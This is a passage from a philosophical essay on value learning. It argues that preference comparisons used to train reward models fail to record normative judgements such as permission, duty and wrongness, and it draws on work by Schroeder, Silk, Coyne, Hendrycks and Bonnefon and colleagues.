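Jane might lack a desire for tea only because she has never thought about it, so lacking the desire cannot be the match for judging that she need not drink tea. Wanting not to drink it cannot be the match either, since she may think tea is optional and be about to have some. If a conativist paired one of the three desires with this judgement anyway, some other judgement would be left without a matching desire.

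### The negation problem

This is the negation problem that Gibbard's complete plans were meant to solve. Mark Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, follows Nicholas Unwin in explaining the problem by counting the places where "not" can go. His example is disapproving of murder, but the count is the same for wanting. "Maya thinks that the system ought to rank by date" has three places for "not". She may not think this, she may think the system doesn't have to, or she may think it ought not to. "Maya wants the system to rank by date" has only two. She may not want it to, or she may want it not to.

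Schroeder has an argument against treating the missing judgement as a desire for something less obvious. Applied to tea, it goes as follows. Suppose the judgement that Jane doesn't have to drink tea is a desire for some unknown thing, X. This judgement contradicts the judgement that she ought to drink tea, so X must be incompatible with her drinking it. By the same reasoning, the judgement that she doesn't have to avoid tea is a desire for something, Y, that is incompatible with her avoiding it. Since Jane must either drink tea or not, X and Y can't both happen, so the two desires conflict. But anyone who thinks tea is optional makes both judgements, and the judgements don't conflict.

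The argument depends on the assumption that contradictory judgements, like contradictory beliefs, are the same attitude towards incompatible things. A non-cognitivist can instead propose a separate attitude of tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval of the same act. Schroeder objects that this names the missing state without explaining why it conflicts with disapproval, and makes the same objection to Gibbard's complete plans. Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, answer that every theory has to take some conflict as basic. They start from the conflict between assent and dissent, and argue that this explains at least as much as starting from a single attitude and stipulating when it is inconsistent.

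### The Frege-Geach problem

The negation problem is the simplest case of the *Frege-Geach problem*, the difficulty of saying what moral words contribute to longer sentences if their meaning lies in the attitudes they express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* discusses the sentence "If lying is wrong, telling your little brother to lie is wrong." A liar who disapproves of nothing can accept this sentence. If she later decides that lying is wrong, it follows that telling her little brother to lie is wrong too. This follows only if "wrong" means the same inside the "if" clause as it does alone, so the word cannot simply be a sign that the speaker disapproves.

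Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that the sentence "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" expresses approval of a pattern in which people who disapprove of lying also disapprove of getting their brothers to lie. Someone who approves of this pattern and disapproves of lying, but does not mind getting her brother to lie, has attitudes that clash. Critics reply that attitudes can clash without contradicting each other. It is absurd to say "It is raining but I don't believe that it is", but both halves could be true. Accepting the premises about lying and rejecting the conclusion seems to be a worse mistake than that.

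Schroeder's own solution adds a part to the attitude. Thinking that murder is wrong might consist in *being for* blaming people for murder, where being for something is a general positive attitude that tends to make a person do it. Thinking that murder is not wrong would then consist in being for *not* blaming people for it. This gives "not" its third place, and the two states conflict the way an intention to go conflicts with an intention not to go. Sentences with "and" and "or" work similarly. Blaming is only an example, and avoiding would work as well.

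The solution has a considerable drawback, which Schroeder (2009) explains in *Synopsis of Being For*. It works only if all sentences, including ordinary factual ones, express the same kind of attitude, so the belief that grass is green must also consist of states of being for. Schroeder shows how this could work in a simple language with words like "and", "not" and "all", but argues that it fails for tense, for words like "might", and for "most". He concludes that expressivism is coherent but very unlikely to be true of the languages people speak, although he thinks its problems are still worth working on.

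Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, offers a solution that matters more for value learning because it starts from a ranking. Suppose a person ranks possibilities by how much she prefers them, with ties allowed. She requires tea if she drinks it in all her top-ranked possibilities, forbids it if she drinks it in none of them, and merely permits it if she drinks it in some but not others. The judgement that she doesn't have to drink tea then consists in having at least one top-ranked possibility without tea. It contradicts the judgement that she ought to drink it because no ranking can have tea in all its top possibilities and also lack it in one. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* likewise argues that "required" and "permissible" contain hidden words like "all" and "some", and that making them explicit removes the problem.

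So a ranking can represent the judgement, but only with a rule that gives its top places a special meaning. Schroeder and Silk agree that something must be added to a simple desire, but disagree about what. For a cognitivist, the judgement is a belief, and the content of a belief can already be negated. On all these theories, a record of which options a person wants more than others leaves out part of what she judges.

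### The formula for comparisons

The formula that developers use to train reward models comes from the usual model of error-prone choice, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call *Boltzmann rationality*. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its expected value, multiplied by a number for how reliably the person chooses. Let that number be 1, and let r(a) and r(b) be the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers a is then exp(r(a)) divided by exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives

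P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. But each probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant k to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes no probability, because (r(a) + k) − (r(b) + k) = r(a) − r(b).

Suppose that one prompt has two acceptable answers, which score 3 and 2, and another has two wrongful answers, which score −3 and −4. The scores differ by 1 in both cases, so the annotator prefers the better answer with the same probability, 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Adding 6 to the scores of the wrongful answers would turn them into 3 and 2 and fit the data exactly as well, so we cannot tell from the comparisons which answers are acceptable.

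Making all four answers respond to one prompt helps only a little. Annotators can then compare the worse acceptable answer with the better wrongful one, and by the formula they will prefer the acceptable one 99.3 per cent of the time. That rate implies a gap of 5 points, but a brilliant answer might also be 5 points better than a dull and harmless one.

The constant matters when even the best answer to a prompt is unacceptable. It does not affect which answer is best, so it would not matter if a system only ever had to find that answer. A chatbot can partly avoid the problem because declining is itself an answer, and annotators can rank a refusal above both wrongful answers. The developer then knows which answer the annotators favour, but not whether they thought the others wrong or just slightly worse than refusing.

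Silk's rule, which permits only the top-ranked answer, cannot separate permissible answers from wrongful ones using these data either. It forbids the acceptable answer that scores 2, and if the annotator sees only the two wrongful answers, it permits the one that scores −3. The rule gives the right results only when the ranking covers all the available options and every permissible one ties for first place. An annotator who chooses the answer she likes better does not provide such a ranking.

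### Permission, indifference and duty

Suppose Maya thinks the system may order people who applied on the same day either by the time they applied or by drawing lots. She applied late in the evening, so she prefers lots and will choose the list made that way every time. Her choices show a clear preference between two options she considers equally permissible. If she instead compares a list that puts foreign surnames last with one that puts disabled applicants last, she may have no preference, yet think both are forbidden.

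An even split between two options can also reflect indifference, indecision or a judgement that the options can't be ranked. In one of Silk's examples, a parent can save only one of her two children and prefers neither rescue to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a free box of tissues to one rescue would decide her choice, but it doesn't. She may not be undecided either, since she may have thought it through and concluded that the two lives can't be ranked. Chip, who has never considered whether he prefers vanilla or chocolate ice cream, is undecided. The formula can fit an even split only by giving both options equal scores, so it predicts that the tissues will make the parent favour the rescue that comes with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that using a single score assumes a person can rank every pair of options, and they suggest using several numbers, or a range of numbers,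 when the person can't.

Comparisons also do not distinguish a duty that overrides a want from a want that is merely stronger. Maya would make the same choice to be truthful about her income whether she wants to be honest more than she wants the advantage of a higher figure, say 5 against 3, or thinks that she has to tell the truth whatever the advantage.

A learner could find out more by increasing the advantage she would gain from lying. If the advantage were worth 6 and honesty were only a want worth 5, the formula predicts that she would tell the truth just 27 per cent of the time. If she were still truthful at 6, 10 and 20, that would be some evidence of a duty, though a learner could fit the same choices by scoring honesty at 25. Suppose instead that she lies at 6. The learner will infer that she preferred to lie, and it may be right. But she may still think that she ought to have told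 the truth, and the data would be identical if she had decided that honesty did not matter when the advantage was that large.

### What other kinds of data recover

The simplest remedy is to ask about each answer separately. If an annotator labels an answer with score r acceptable with probability 1/(1 + exp(−r)), she is equally likely to accept or reject an answer that scores zero. Adding a constant to every score now changes the predictions, so the data can determine where zero lies.

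Another remedy is to let annotators say that neither answer is acceptable. In the Boltzmann model we can treat "neither" as a third option with a score of zero. The two pairs of answers, which comparisons could not tell apart, then look very different:

| | Prefers the better answer, if she must choose | Labels each answer acceptable | Chooses "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers (3 and 2) | 0.73 | 0.95 and 0.88 | 0.04 |
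| Wrongful answers (−3 and −4) | 0.73 | 0.05 and 0.02 | 0.94 |

Labelling each option as acceptable or unacceptable tells the learner more than a "neither" option does. An annotator who picks one answer from a pair has not said whether the other was acceptable too. If she labels every available option, including doing nothing, the learner can also tell which option, if any, is required, because an option is required when it is the only acceptable one. She still needs a way to say that she has no view, or the learner will confuse the third and fourth rows of Gregory's table.

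An early system that used such labels, described in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), relied on a classifier that an earlier project had trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the proper thing, so the strip comes with its own labels. The classifier was right up to 90 per cent of the time on the strip, and 83 and 85 per cent of the time on two other collections of text. But a label that only separates Goofus's behaviour from Gallant's cannot mark an act as merely permitted, such as putting on one's sports kit, which is neither exemplary nor bad.

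Al Nahian and colleagues used the classifier to guide agents in text-based games. In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or more slowly by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. They warn that the sum of a reward for good behaviour and a reward for finishing the task is hard to tune, because the agent may pursue one at the expense of the other or settle on a compromise that achieves neither. They had more success when the agent learned the task from its ordinary reward and the classifier re-ranked the agent's possible actions at each step. Adding the rewards treats a norm as one more want, which a large enough task reward can outweigh. Re-ranking gives the norm a separate role, although it only biases the agent's choice.

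A developer can also train two models on separate data, one to score how helpful an answer is and the other to score how harmful it is, with zero as the limit on harm. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, uses these scores to train the system to be as helpful as it can while keeping its average harm score within the limit. The zero point marks the boundary between harmful and harmless answers, which comparisons leave out, and being helpful does not make a harmful answer harmless. However, because the limit applies to the average, the system can still give some harmful answers if enough others are safe.

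Written rules can state most of the missing distinctions directly, since they can contain "must", "may" and "if". For example, no single comparison of two lists could convey the condition in "Rank by date, unless the agency advertised the flat only at night". Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that whoever writes a fixed set of rules has to get every complication right in advance, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose system. They are also dissatisfied with Constitutional AI, which trains a language model on written principles, because the model's reasoning from the principles to an answer remains hidden inside a neural network.

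Their alternative, GRACE, keeps the reasons outside the network. A *moral module* stores reasons, each linking a kind of fact to a kind of action, along with priorities between some of them. It uses these to determine which kinds of action are permitted in the situation. An ordinary AI agent then pursues its task within those limits, and a guard blocks any action outside them.

Jahn and colleagues describe a therapy assistant that starts with a reason to protect sensitive data and a stronger reason to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the assistant protects it and does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable, and the moral module adds this as a reason that overrides data protection. The adviser has supplied a verdict, the reason for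 it and the action the assistant should have taken, whereas a comparison would have recorded only that reporting was better than doing nothing. The module also records that the duty to report overrides data protection, whatever numbers one might attach to them.

The proposal has the kind of gap that the negation problem suggests. In a later message, the patient pleads with the agent not to intervene. The module has no priority between following his wish and reporting the risk, so it permits both and the agent chooses. The module would be in the same state whether an adviser had considered the conflict and judged either action permissible or had never considered it. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are still building the full system, so they have not yet evaluated how well it learns from real advisers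 or how much it reduces performance.

### Whether a richer reward function would be enough

A defender of reward learning can reply that a reward function can represent most of these distinctions, because it may depend on anything its designers like. A reward of zero can mark the limit of what is permissible. If the benefits of wrongdoing have a maximum, a penalty larger than that maximum ensures that no benefit outweighs a duty. Silk's rule can turn a suitable ranking into verdicts about what is required.

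The reply is right about what reward functions can represent, but risk complicates the matter. If a wrongful act has a penalty of 100 and the greatest possible benefit is 10, a system that maximises expected reward will accept any risk of wrongdoing below 10 per cent to get that benefit. Some people may think of their duties this way and others would refuse the risk, so the designers would need to ask people which view they hold.

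More comparisons of the usual kind would not provide the remaining information either. To set the zero point, the learner needs labels or a "neither" option. To distinguish a duty from a strong want, it needs data on the same choice at many levels of benefit, and on what people think they ought to have done when they gave in. It also needs judgements about circumstances that have not arisen, such as whether Maya would still think the system ought to rank by date if the agency had advertised the flat only at night.

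## Whether the data of value learning record wants or judgements

Most researchers who train AI systems on human data do not say what state of mind the data record. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gathered 576 papers that cite four influential works on training from human feedback. They kept the 94 that treated values as a central subject and read them closely to identify the conception of values in each. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The reviewers had not planned to ask whether a paper defined values, but added the question when they saw how few did.

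The sample partly explains this result. All four starting works are about learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use the term "preference", and a review that started from machine ethics might have found something different. But the sample does cover the methods that developers mostly use. It also suggests that many researchers take for granted that preferences represent human values adequately, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list as the first assumption of the preferentist approach. Researchers apply the word "preference" to purchases, star ratings and verdicts about harm, although these are evidence of different things.

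### Choices, commitment and weakness of will

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to reading every choice as a preference. Someone who feels ill when she hears about torture, and tries to stop it, acts from what Sen called sympathy, because she will feel better if it stops. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse, but she tries to stop it because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than another available option.

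Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first boy then has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

The second boy reasons like a simple preference learner. He knows the first boy would have chosen the small apple and infers that it will satisfy him. But the first boy wanted the large one and would have taken the small one only because he thought he ought to.

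If a desire is any state that disposes a person to act, the first boy has a desire to take the small apple, and Gregory would say that this desire is his judgement about what he has reason to do. Choices can therefore record people's judgements about their own conduct. But the boy's judgement is about what he ought to take when the choice is his, and it doesn't imply that someone else handing out apples should give him the small one. A system that infers from his choices that he prefers small apples, and gives him one, has misinterpreted those choices even though it predicts them perfectly.

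Weakness of will is the opposite case. If Maya overstates her income on the form while thinking that she ought not to, her choice shows what moved her but not what she judged. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a learner that partly accounts for this. In one of their examples, a person walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes into the shop instead. A learner that assumes she is consistent will infer that she likes doughnuts more. Theirs can also allow for the possibility that she gave in to temptation.

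The model assumes that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. In a simple version, a reward worth U that is d minutes away feels worth U/(1 + d). Suppose the walker values a salad at 10 and a doughnut at 6, and sets out five minutes from the doughnut shop and eight from the café. The doughnut then feels worth 6/6, or 1, and the salad 10/9, or about 1.1, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the salad, still three minutes away, 10/4, or 2.5, so she goes in. The learner compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discount rates by how probable each makes her route, and it can infer that she values the salad more although she ate the doughnut.

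Researchers have since modelled other mistakes, such as a person's misunderstanding of how her surroundings work. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) mentions methods that infer this misunderstanding, either from her errors or together with her reward function. It also cites a 2021 finding that human irrationality can help a learner that models it correctly.

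But a learner has to assume something about how people go wrong, because it can't work this out from their behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a reward function and a way of planning, and that choosing the simplest combination does not solve the problem. If Maya lies on the form, she may have wanted the advantage, or she may have wanted to be honest but failed.

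Even a correct model of temptation recovers only what a person wants when the temptation is far off. That is often close to what she thinks she ought to do, but Maya could calmly plan for weeks to overstate her income while thinking it wrong. The timing of her behaviour would not suggest temptation.

Imitating what people do has a similar weakness. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) describe a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching polite pedestrians, and suggest that on a crowded New York street it would have become a "demon wheelchair". The New Yorkers whose jostling it copied might still have thought that nobody ought to jostle.

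### What developers ask annotators

Ratings should be easier to interpret than choices because a developer can ask for whatever she wants to know, but the questions developers ask vary. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, which told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator following these instructions judges the quality of an answer, which she can do even if she dislikes it. DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator who thinks that rule is silly should still report when an answer breaks it.

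Some of the data that developers call preferences come from annotators choosing the worse answer. When Anthropic was training an assistant in 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two. In training, the developers then treated the other answer as the preferred one. An annotator who followed this instruction was reporting which answer was worse, not expressing a liking or, strictly, saying what the system ought to have done.

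Coyne gives several sample questions and sorts them by the role each suggests for the annotator. They also differ in the state of mind that a sincere answer would express:

| Question | What a sincere answer expresses |
|---|---|
| Which output do you prefer? | A want, a liking or an overall assessment |
| "Which best fits company policy?" | A belief about what the company has decided |
| "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A belief about other people's reactions |
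| "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | A belief about a fact |
| "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A normative judgement about the system |

Only the last question is directly about what the system ought to do. Judgements about help and harm come close, but they can differ from judgements about what the system ought to do. Someone may think that a frank answer about a poor prognosis will harm the patient who asked for it, but that the system ought to give it because he has a right to know. If she is asked only which of two answers is less harmful, she will choose the evasive one, and the developer will train the system to do something she thinks it ought not to do.

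The first question is the hardest to interpret, because "prefer" has the several meanings that Hausman distinguished. An annotator comparing answers about holiday plans will often choose the same one whichever meaning they use. But if the prompt asks for a cruel joke about a colleague, the annotator may laugh at one answer and think the system ought to have given the other.

### Extending, giving evidence and exercising authority

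Coyne distinguishes three reasons a developer might have to follow an annotator's answer. Annotators may *extend* the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply *evidence* of some fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community finds it offensive. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider public.

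If annotators are there to extend the designers' views, they should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with an annotator can overrule her. It then makes sense to recruit people who already tend to agree with the designers, and to check their work against the designers' own answers. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they marked down applicants who agreed with them on less than 75 per cent of test cases. When the annotators do the job well, such data record their beliefs about what OpenAI's researchers favour rather than their own wants or judgements.

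Annotators who supply evidence need knowledge of the subject, so a developer should choose doctors or pharmacists to check a dosage. Agreement among them is a good sign. If the fact in question is what a community thinks, a representative sample is enough, and disagreement may be what the developer needs to record. Coyne places Bai and colleagues in this second case, because they did not select crowdworkers for agreement on what was helpful or harmless and mostly let them interpret the two words "as they see fit".

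Authority is different because it depends on who the annotators are, not on whether they are right. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has any, but a random or representative group might, provided the developer agrees to be bound by its answers. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. The developer should then not remove people for disagreeing with one another or with the company. One might object that annotators answer to the company that pays them, but Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies that then act independently.

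These roles do not determine whether annotators should report wants or judgements. Suppose the letting agency gives a representative group of applicants authority over its ranking system. If it asks each applicant which list she prefers, Maya will choose one with her own name at the top, and the others will probably put their own names first. If it asks how the system ought to rank applicants, Maya will say by date. Either question lets the applicants exercise authority, but the answers would produce different systems. Similarly, designers who use annotators to extend their own views can ask them to predict either what the designers would like or what the designers think is right.

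The choice is more constrained when annotators supply evidence. If the agency wants to know which ranking is fair, Maya's view that the date order is fair may be evidence, but her wish to be first is not. Her wish is the evidence the agency needs if it wants to know which ranking would please applicants.

Coyne thinks many pipelines combine the roles in ways that defeat their purpose. Designers cannot consistently treat annotators as representatives of the public and also dismiss those who disagree with the designers. Vague instructions cause a less visible problem, because an annotator told to look for harmlessness may apply company policy, her own view or her guess about what the public thinks, and the reward model then learns from a mixture of all three. A company may also claim that its system reflects public values when the data mainly extend the company's own.

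Coyne's remedy is to separate the qualities a system should have and collect data on each in the way that suits it. The designers might decide on the system's tone, experts might check its facts, and a representative body might decide whether it should take a stand on who won the 2020 American election. This would be a considerable improvement, although the people writing each question would still need to specify whether respondents should give a want or a judgement.

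The problem changes when a language model does the annotators' work. Smart and colleagues found so many papers that used models in place of people that they added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any humans. Coyne takes the written principles in Constitutional AI to extend the designers' views. The model's verdicts are more like evidence, drawn from its training text, of how people use words such as "harmful". Maya's want to be first could hardly influence such a verdict, and her judgement could do so only if people had written similar things in that text.

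### Experiments on annotation

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether a developer can work out the judgement from facts that annotators report. The items were pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and online comments. One group of annotators said whether an item had certain features, for instance whether a dog looked aggressive. Another group read a rule against those features, such as a landlord's ban on aggressive dogs, and said whether the item broke it.

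The annotators who described features produced more apparent violations than those who applied the rule, which suggests that judging a violation involves more than spotting the feature. The average difference ranged from 8 per cent for the dress code to 20 per cent for the dogs, and models trained on the descriptions predicted correspondingly more violations. People seem to set a higher bar when they know that their answer amounts to an accusation. A developer who wants their judgement about a violation therefore has to ask for it rather than infer it from their descriptions. Even so, someone can judge that a dog breaks the landlord's rule without judging that the landlord ought to have the rule or that software ought to enforce it.

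Dandekar and colleagues tested whether annotators' beliefs about a system's abilities affect which behaviour they favour. They give the example of a car that can reach its destination quickly by a road along the edge of a cliff or slowly by a road far from the cliff. An annotator who assumes the car drives perfectly may favour the cliff road. If the car then learns to take that road but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

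In the experiment, one group first watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely, a second watched a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 from each group, using only the answers given with extreme confidence.

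Participants who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that these comparisons only record which clip participants liked more, because the clips were no more or less pleasant to watch after a video of a crash.

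We cannot tell from the experiment whether participants were reporting a want or a judgement. Someone who thinks the car drives badly has reason both to want it to slow down and to think that it ought to. The finding does mean that a reward learner can wrongly treat a belief about ability as a value. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators what a system can and cannot do. In a simulation where half of the agent's moves were random, labels based on the assumption of perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, against −7.36 for labels based on the true error rate. But when only a tenth of the moves were random, assuming perfect control gave the better result.

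Some ratings may not record any settled state of mind. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers that the same annotator gave to identical or similar material. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm in two requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's output while suppressing its safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0.

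One analysis of PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. It attributed 25 of these to *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion but have to give one. It classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

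In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts rather than just adding random error.

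That conclusion may be too strong, because removing inconsistent annotators could remove people with moderate views along with careless ones. An annotator who gives every dangerous prompt 100 cannot be inconsistent, but one who uses the middle of the scale easily can be. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics did little or nothing to explain who was inconsistent, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

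Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers do not reflect genuine preferences. But consistency alone would not show that an answer records a want, because a judgement about harm can be as stable as a liking. For weeks, Maya has wanted to be first and has also thought that the system ought to rank by date. If the agency always asked her the same question, her answers would be consistent whether it asked what she wanted or what the system ought to do.

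### Data sets of moral judgements

Some researchers have asked people directly for moral judgements. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples in five parts. In the part on common-sense morality, a model reads a short account of something the narrator did and predicts whether people would call it clearly wrong. For the part on utilitarianism, people instead judged which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. Hendrycks and colleagues used the usual formula for comparisons to learn a score from these answers. The score measures how well off people judge somebody to be, not what they think anyone ought to do.

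Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgements compiled from several collections, including ETHICS. A user typed in an action and Delphi replied with a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Human checkers agreed with about 92 per cent of its verdicts on test cases. Users soon found that they could change some verdicts from disapproval to approval by adding that the act would make everybody happy. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in 2022 that a model of crowdworkers' ethical judgements describes their opinions, and that its verdicts should not be treated as moral guidance.

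Kim and colleagues had made the same objection to the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. They thought "Opinions about a Machine" would be a better title. They argued that we cannot infer that deception is wrong from the fact that many people think it is. They question what a designer may conclude from the data, but do not dispute that the data record judgements.

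A more immediate limitation for value learning is that ETHICS and Delphi mostly cover what humans ought to do, and people may not hold machines to the same norms. In a 2015 study, Bertram Malle and colleagues gave participants a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to, and blamed the robot more when it did not. A system that had learned only what people think humans ought to do would have predicted the judgements about the robot badly.

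The Moral Machine's questions are at least about a machine, but they don't cover what people want for themselves. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan had already asked about both moral judgements and personal wants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one of their surveys, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants liked the idea of other people buying such cars, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. Many people are therefore in Maya's position, and a carmaker that learned from sales would build a different car from one that learned from moral judgements.

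### Asking for both

A data set from OpenAI comes closer than most to recording wants and judgements side by side. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes their views suggested, deferred others and set some aside. OpenAI kept the final decision, so the participants had no authority in Coyne's sense, but their answers could still serve as evidence. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting data set. Participants saw up to 20 contentious prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. They also rated what an answer should do or avoid.

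CoVal contains 18,384 assessments with both a personal ranking and a ranking for the world. Participants could also mark answers as unacceptable. Hitzig and colleagues focus on the criteria rather than the rankings, so their results do not show how far the two rankings differ.

On one prompt, about whether people should stop eating beef, eight of 14 participants ranked the answers identically for themselves and for the world. Four more differed only in which answers they tied. The other two reversed at least one pair, and one of them ranked an answer about beef's place in many cultures first for themselves and last for the world. Fourteen people and one prompt are too few to establish how often the two rankings differ in general. The prompt also gave participants little personal stake in the result, unlike Maya's application.

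Asking people for a personal ranking does not guarantee that they will report what they like, as their written reasons show. Several explained their personal rankings by saying that an answer was balanced or left the decision to the individual, which are reasons to think it a good answer for anyone. One called it "wrong" to put people off food they love. The ranking for the world is not quite a judgement about what the system ought to do either, because people were asked which answer would be better, not which answers the system may give.

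The labels for unacceptable answers come closer to that. Four of the 14 participants gave the same personal ranking of the four answers. One found nothing unacceptable, two rejected only the answer that told people to stop eating beef, and the fourth rejected two answers. The participant whose rankings differed most rejected the answer telling people to stop, yet ranked it second for the world. These cases confirm the limits of comparisons, since no learner could have recovered the labels from the rankings.

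Participants rated the criteria from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether an answer should do something or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Many criteria include the kind of condition that a comparison leaves out, such as staying neutral about a universal basic income unless there is overwhelming evidence either way. But each rating combines a judgement about what an answer should do with how much the participant cares. Someone who is sure that an answer ought to cite its sources, but does not much care whether it does, has no obvious way to express both in one number.

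In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues tested whether these criteria predicted how 982 people would rank new answers. Individual participants gave the higher rank to the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Some of the misses may have come from people who liked an answer that did not do what they thought it should. But participants also disagreed with one another, and the three answers to each prompt were versions of the same original, so participants may often have had little reason to prefer one.

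## What a system should follow when judgement and preference conflict

Maya's case is invented, but the surveys about self-driving cars suggest that many real people have a similar conflict. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* reports six of these surveys, which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran online between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 participants. Participants considered a car that could save pedestrians only by killing someone else, usually its own passenger. All were US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, so they may not represent Americans in general.

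### Cars that people approve of but would rather not own

Most participants judged that the car should sacrifice its passenger when that would save many lives. When 182 people rated the most moral way to program such cars, their median answer was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). In another survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

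Judgement and preference conflicted when the researchers asked about buying a car. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car, either alone or with someone else, such as a family member. Even those who imagined a relative in the car rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale on average. But the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

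Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they would be with other people's cars working that way, and once for how likely they would be to buy such a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and only 33 for purchase.

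Participants seemed to want what they judged right as long as the car belonged to someone else. A conativist could take this as evidence that the judgement is a desire, outweighed only by the stronger desire to stay alive. Gregory could answer that people have a selfish reason to want other drivers' cars to spare pedestrians, since they are often pedestrians themselves. We can establish from the surveys that there is a conflict, but not what kind of state the judgement is.

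The participants' normative judgements about morality and law also differed. In a survey of 376 people, the median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70, but average agreement that the law should enforce it stayed below the midpoint, even when an algorithm could save ten lives. Perhaps some thought the sacrifice admirable but not something anyone may demand. Designers who want to follow people's judgements would need to know whether people think the car ought to make the sacrifice or only that it would be good if it did.

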